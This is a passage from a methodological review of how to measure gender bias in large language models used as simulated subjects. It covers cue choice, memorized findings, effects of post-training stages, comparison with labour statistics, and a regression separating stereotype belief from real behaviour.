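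Gui and Toubia's remedy is to tell the model about the experiment, including that the price is random. This reduced the error in every model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. It is less suitable for an audit of gender bias, because telling the model that the experiment is about gender may suppress the effect.

The direction of a measured gender gap can depend on which cue signals the user's gender. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice. They signalled the user's gender and race through names, earlier conversations or an explicit statement. In eight of the nine combinations of model and type of advice, at least two cues gave gender gaps with opposite signs and non-overlapping confidence intervals. A researcher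 using only one cue would have found a gap in a different direction from the majority of cues 22.6% of the time.

With up to a million prompts per cue, even a tiny gap can have a narrow confidence interval, so these reversals don't show that the models treated women and men very differently. Names never contradicted the majority for gender. Conversations differ in topic and reading level as well as in the user's gender, which could explain some of the disagreement. Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several realistic cues, reporting each one separately, and checking beforehand what else each cue conveys.

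### Findings the model has read

Many experiments on models reuse famous tasks whose results may be in the training data. A model may, for example, repeat the finding that women make more safe choices on Holt and Laury's lottery list without being more cautious when it answers as a woman in other tasks. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites replications in which GPT-4 reproduced 73–81% of the main effects in dozens of published psychology experiments. This rate is hard to interpret if the model was trained on the results. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) points out that a match is a poor guide to other scenarios if it depends on the model having seen the scenario in training.

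One way to check whether a model has memorized a study is to ask it for the published result. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) gave a model the reference and main claim of each paper without the data, and flagged the paper if the model's answer came within 0.05 of the published effect size. The gender gap on the lottery list is 0.17, so an answer of 0.2, the conventional "small effect", would be flagged even if the model had not memorized the result. The check could also miss a model that gets the number wrong but has memorized that women were more cautious.

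Another way to check for recall is to test a model on results published after its training data ended. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) tested a version of GPT-4o whose training data ended in October 2023, and found that the model predicted results from papers published in 2024 better than those from any earlier year. This is evidence against simple recall, though economists often circulate drafts long before publication, so the training data may have included some of the 2024 results. Those results may also have been easier to predict.

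New tasks are a better test, provided that researchers also give them to people. If a model's gender gap disappears when a choice between two delivery routes replaces the list of lotteries, the model may have been reproducing published findings. But the human gender gap also varies by task, so women and men may not differ on delivery routes either.

### Before and after post-training

Comparing an old model with a new one doesn't isolate the effect of post-training, because they also differ in size and training text. OLMo 3 allows a cleaner comparison because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, published the model at each stage of training.

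In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked the 7-billion-parameter version of a language model, at four stages of training, to write stories about people in 15 occupations. The prompts did not specify gender. Compared with the model before post-training, the odds that the character was a woman were 2.31 times as high after training on example answers, 2.77 times as high after training on preferences between answers, and 3.14 times as high after training on tasks with checkable answers. An odds ratio of 3.14 would raise a probability of 50% to 76%. The occupational stereotypes persisted, so post-training mainly made characters more likely to be women overall.

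Part of the first jump may come from the prompts. The model before post-training can't follow instructions, so it was given the opening of a story to continue, while the later stages were asked to write a story. The three later stages had the same prompt, and between them the odds rose by a factor of only 1.36, enough to raise a probability from 50% to 58%. Even before post-training, the model gave nearly all of 84 candidate occupations a higher share of women than official statistics do. The example answers don't explain the tilt either, since they contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones and mostly associated the 15 occupations with men.

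Post-training can affect decisions as well as stories. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten models choose between job applicants before and after post-training. Post-training made the models 3.6% less likely on average to choose older applicants, and in the OLMo models this shift arose during training on example answers. The finding concerns age, so it doesn't show whether post-training also creates gender gaps in hiring. To learn when a gender effect arose in training, researchers need to compare versions of the model from each stage on the task where they found the effect.

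An association can also exist at every stage. In *SPAGBias*, Su, Lou and colleagues (2026) studied the gender that models associate with 62 urban spaces. They found gendered patterns in a large collection of web text, in Llama 3 8B before and after it learned to follow instructions, and in two reward models, which score answers during post-training. The reward models gave higher scores to answers that put women in kitchens and men in garages. Su and colleagues caution that these pieces don't all belong to one model's training, so comparing them can't establish that one stage caused the next. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which studied cognitive biases (systematic errors of judgement) rather than gender, separated the stages more directly and found that pretraining was the main source of these biases.

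### What a comparison with official statistics shows

For *Race and Gender in LLM-Generated Personas*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had four models generate over 1.5 million profiles of American workers in 41 occupations. The prompt named only the occupation and the country. Each profile had a separate field for gender, so the researchers did not have to infer it from names. Gautam and colleagues report that tools that infer gender or race from names have had error rates from 4.6% to 86% in tests.

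They compared the profiles with US labour statistics. If $w_o$ is the official share of women in occupation $o$ and $m_o$ is their share in a model's profiles, the regression is

$$\log\frac{m_o}{1-m_o} = \alpha + \beta\,(w_o - 0.36)$$

where 0.36 is the share of women in the median occupation. The intercept $\alpha$ shows whether a model includes too many or too few women in a typical occupation. The slope $\beta$ shows how sharply their share rises from male-dominated to female-dominated jobs. Putting the published coefficients for two of the models into this formula gives the following shares.

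| Women in official statistics | Women in GPT-4's profiles | Women in Gemini 2.5's profiles |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 6% |
| 36% | 47% | 28% |
| 50% | 88% | 51% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 94% |

GPT-4's profiles exaggerate real gender imbalances, with too few women in male-dominated jobs and too few men in female-dominated ones. In more balanced jobs, they can reverse the majority. For example, a job where 40% of real workers are women would be 61% female in the profiles. Gemini 2.5's profiles are much closer to the real proportions.

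Van der Linden and colleagues classify the exaggeration as small in GPT-4 and negligible in Gemini. They seem to have averaged the slope over the whole range of occupations, which hides how steep GPT-4's curve is in the middle. Around the median occupation, the share of women in GPT-4's profiles rises by about 3.7 percentage points for each percentage point in the statistics.

The combined results for all four models are misleading, so the separate results are a better guide. The combined results put women 6.1 points below their real share in the median occupation, but GPT-4, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral Medium each put women 7 to 11 points above it, and only Gemini put them below.

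Some jobs also depart from the curve. Women were most overrepresented in professions such as engineering and software development, where most real workers are men, but truck drivers, construction workers and electricians were men even more often than in reality. The models may therefore have responded to an occupation's status as well as its share of women.

This audit can detect exaggeration and reversal, but it can't show that a mistaken belief caused them. A model might estimate the share of women in a job correctly and still pick the likelier gender too often. For example, if 70% of workers in a job are women, the odds that a worker is a woman are 2.33 to 1. A model that squared these odds would make 84% of the workers women. To test for belief, researchers would also need people's estimates of the share of women in each job, as in the comparison by Chen and colleagues.

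### Separating belief from behaviour

If a stereotype causes a gender effect, tasks with a stronger stereotype should show a larger gap. Born and colleagues found this pattern in the terms that models advised women and men to negotiate. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) found a similar pattern for 22 roles in four countries. When researchers asked models directly which gender fits each role, the answers correlated with those of local people at 0.81 on average. When researchers measured the models' associations indirectly, the correlation fell by about 0.23 and the share of men rose from 44% to 66%.

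The study compares this with film and television, where about 75% of characters are men. A model's associations may therefore come partly from fiction rather than from what people say they believe. This evidence is weak because any shift towards men would have brought the models closer to 75%.

Grading tasks by stereotype can't separate belief from behaviour if the two rise and fall together. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025), a study of political stereotypes, uses a formula in which people exaggerate real differences. If $\mu_F$ and $\mu_M$ are the true averages for women and men, people believe that women's average is

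$$(1+\gamma)\,\mu_F - \gamma\,\mu_M$$

where $\gamma$ measures the exaggeration. Applying the same rule to men makes the believed gap $1 + 2\gamma$ times the real one. If $\gamma$ were the same for every task, the two gaps would be perfectly correlated and only their sizes would differ.

Researchers therefore need tasks where people's beliefs about how women and men differ don't match how they behave. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) comes close, because it used survey questions on which women and men did not differ significantly. Some of the 37 models it tested still answered differently as women than as men. The effect was small. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, which responded to gender most consistently, it was a tenth of the human standard deviation. The effect doesn't reflect a known difference in behaviour, but it isn't evidence of a stereotype without data on how people expected women and men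 to answer.

It also helps to include questions where neither belief nor behaviour predicts a gender gap. *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) asked older models to respond as women and as men when judging plain facts, such as whether a circle is round. Versions of GPT-3.5 gave significantly different answers for the two genders. A model that fails this check will probably also show gender gaps unrelated to stereotypes in other tasks.

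Averages can make a model look better calibrated than it is. In *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) had six models rate the personality of a newly hired woman or man in four languages. When Syn-Pro, a model built for Japanese, answered in Japanese, it rated women as more emotional than men by 0.54 standard deviations, close to the gap of 0.47 in how Japanese people rate themselves. Within that average, however, it exaggerated the gap in sentimentality (0.63 against 0.39) and showed almost none in anxiety, where Japanese women rate themselves slightly higher than men do. In Korean, Claude Opus 4.5 rated women as more emotional by 2.04 standard deviations, about five times the gap in how Koreans rate themselves. Because the benchmark is how people describe themselves, not what they believe about women and men, Claude may have exaggerated a real difference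 or accurately reproduced an exaggerated belief.

### A regression with both benchmarks

With enough tasks, a regression can compare the two explanations directly. For each task $i$,

$$\Delta_{\text{model},i} = a + b_1\,\Delta_{\text{belief},i} + b_2\,\Delta_{\text{behaviour},i} + \varepsilon_i$$

where each $\Delta$ is the women's rate minus the men's. A model that follows belief has a $b_1$ near 1 and a $b_2$ near 0, and one that follows behaviour has the opposite. The intercept $a$ captures a tilt that is the same in every task, such as one that post-training might add.

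In this invented example, the figures are percentage-point gaps in how often women and men make the cautious choice.

| Task | Believed gap | Actual gap | Model's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| B | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| C | 8 | −2 | 10 |
| D | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| E | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| F | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The regression gives

$$\Delta_{\text{model}} = 1.5 + 0.96\,\Delta_{\text{belief}} - 0.08\,\Delta_{\text{behaviour}}$$

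The 95% confidence interval is 0.64 to 1.28 for belief and −0.46 to 0.30 for behaviour, so this model's gender effects clearly follow belief. Task C illustrates this, because people expect women to be more cautious when they are actually slightly less cautious, and the model's decisions match the expectation. With only six tasks, the intercept of 1.5 could easily be due to chance.

If the actual gaps had been 6, 5, 4, 3, 0 and 0, with everything else the same, their correlation with the believed gaps would have been 0.97 instead of almost zero. The regression would still explain 97% of the variation in the model's gaps, but it would no longer show whether they came from belief or behaviour. The coefficient would be 0.68 on belief (interval −0.6 to 1.9) and 0.55 on behaviour (interval −1.8 to 2.9).

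A correlation of $r$ between the two predictors multiplies the uncertainty by $1/\sqrt{1-r^2}$, which is about four when $r$ is 0.97. Making up for this would take about 16 times as many tasks of the same kind. Looking for tasks like C would take far less work.

Noisy human data can also favour the wrong explanation. Sampling noise in the measured behaviour gaps pulls their coefficient towards zero. If noise made up half of the variation in these gaps, and belief and behaviour were unrelated, a true coefficient of 1 would come out at about 0.5. If belief and behaviour were related, the coefficient on belief would also include some of the effect of behaviour. The human experiments therefore need to be large, especially because real gender gaps are small.

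### A complete test of one claim

The claim to test is that telling a model it is a woman makes it more cautious because people believe that women are cautious. The researcher chooses one version of the model, ideally one with public copies from before and after post-training, and writes 60 new decisions about money, health and travel. The researcher then uses a pilot study with human participants to select decisions for which the believed and actual gender gaps have a correlation below 0.5, including some where people expect women to be bolder. Holt and Laury's list is included as a famous task to compare with the new ones.

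At least 1,000 women and 1,000 men make each decision, so the gap between their choices has a margin of error of about 4 points. A separate group guesses what the women and men chose.

The model makes each decision 200 times per gender with each of three cues: a direct statement, a set of names matched for class and age, and a short description with pronouns. In additional runs, the women and men have the same stated age, job, income and family. The researcher also includes rewordings and placebo changes, and balances the order of the options. If the model's true gap varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of its average gap for one cue is

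$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1^2}{60} + \frac{0.5}{60 \times 200}} \approx 1.4 \text{ points}$$

The test would then detect an average gap of 4 points 80% of the time. A human effect size of 0.2 corresponds to a gap of about 8 points.

Before running the model, the researcher registers the analysis and these criteria:

| Question | Counts for the claim | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model more cautious as a woman? | The gap is significantly above zero and above the placebo's | The 90% interval lies within 5 points of zero, or the gap is significantly reversed |
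| Does the gap depend on the cue? | All three cues give the same direction, and at least half the gap remains when the personal details match | Only one cue produces the gap, or matching the details removes it |
| Is the model repeating a published finding? | The gap in the new tasks is at least half as large as on the lottery list | The gap appears only on the lottery list |
| Does the gap follow belief? | $b_1$ is significantly above zero and significantly larger than $b_2$ | $b_2$ is significantly larger than $b_1$ |

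The claim has to pass the test in every row. If it fails only the second, because matching incomes removes the gap, the model is still more cautious when told that it is a woman, but the cause is an assumption about women's incomes. If it fails only the fourth, the model is probably reproducing women's real behaviour. Any result between the two columns, such as a gap that two of the cues produce and the third reverses, leaves the claim undecided.

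Running the same tasks on the model as it was before post-training shows where the effect began. If $b_1$ was already about as large, the model learned the stereotype from its pretraining text. If post-training changes only the intercept $a$, it has added a general shift towards caution in women without changing how the effect varies across tasks.
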